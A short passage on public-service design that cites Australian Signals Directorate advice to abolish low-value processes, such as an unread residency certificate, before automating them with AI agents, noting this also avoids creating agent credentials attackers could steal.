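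Some services can improve without an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that organisations consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes before automating them. If an office demands a residency certificate that no official ever reads, abolishing the certificate saves people more time than having an agent issue it in minutes. It also avoids creating agent credentials that an attacker could steal.
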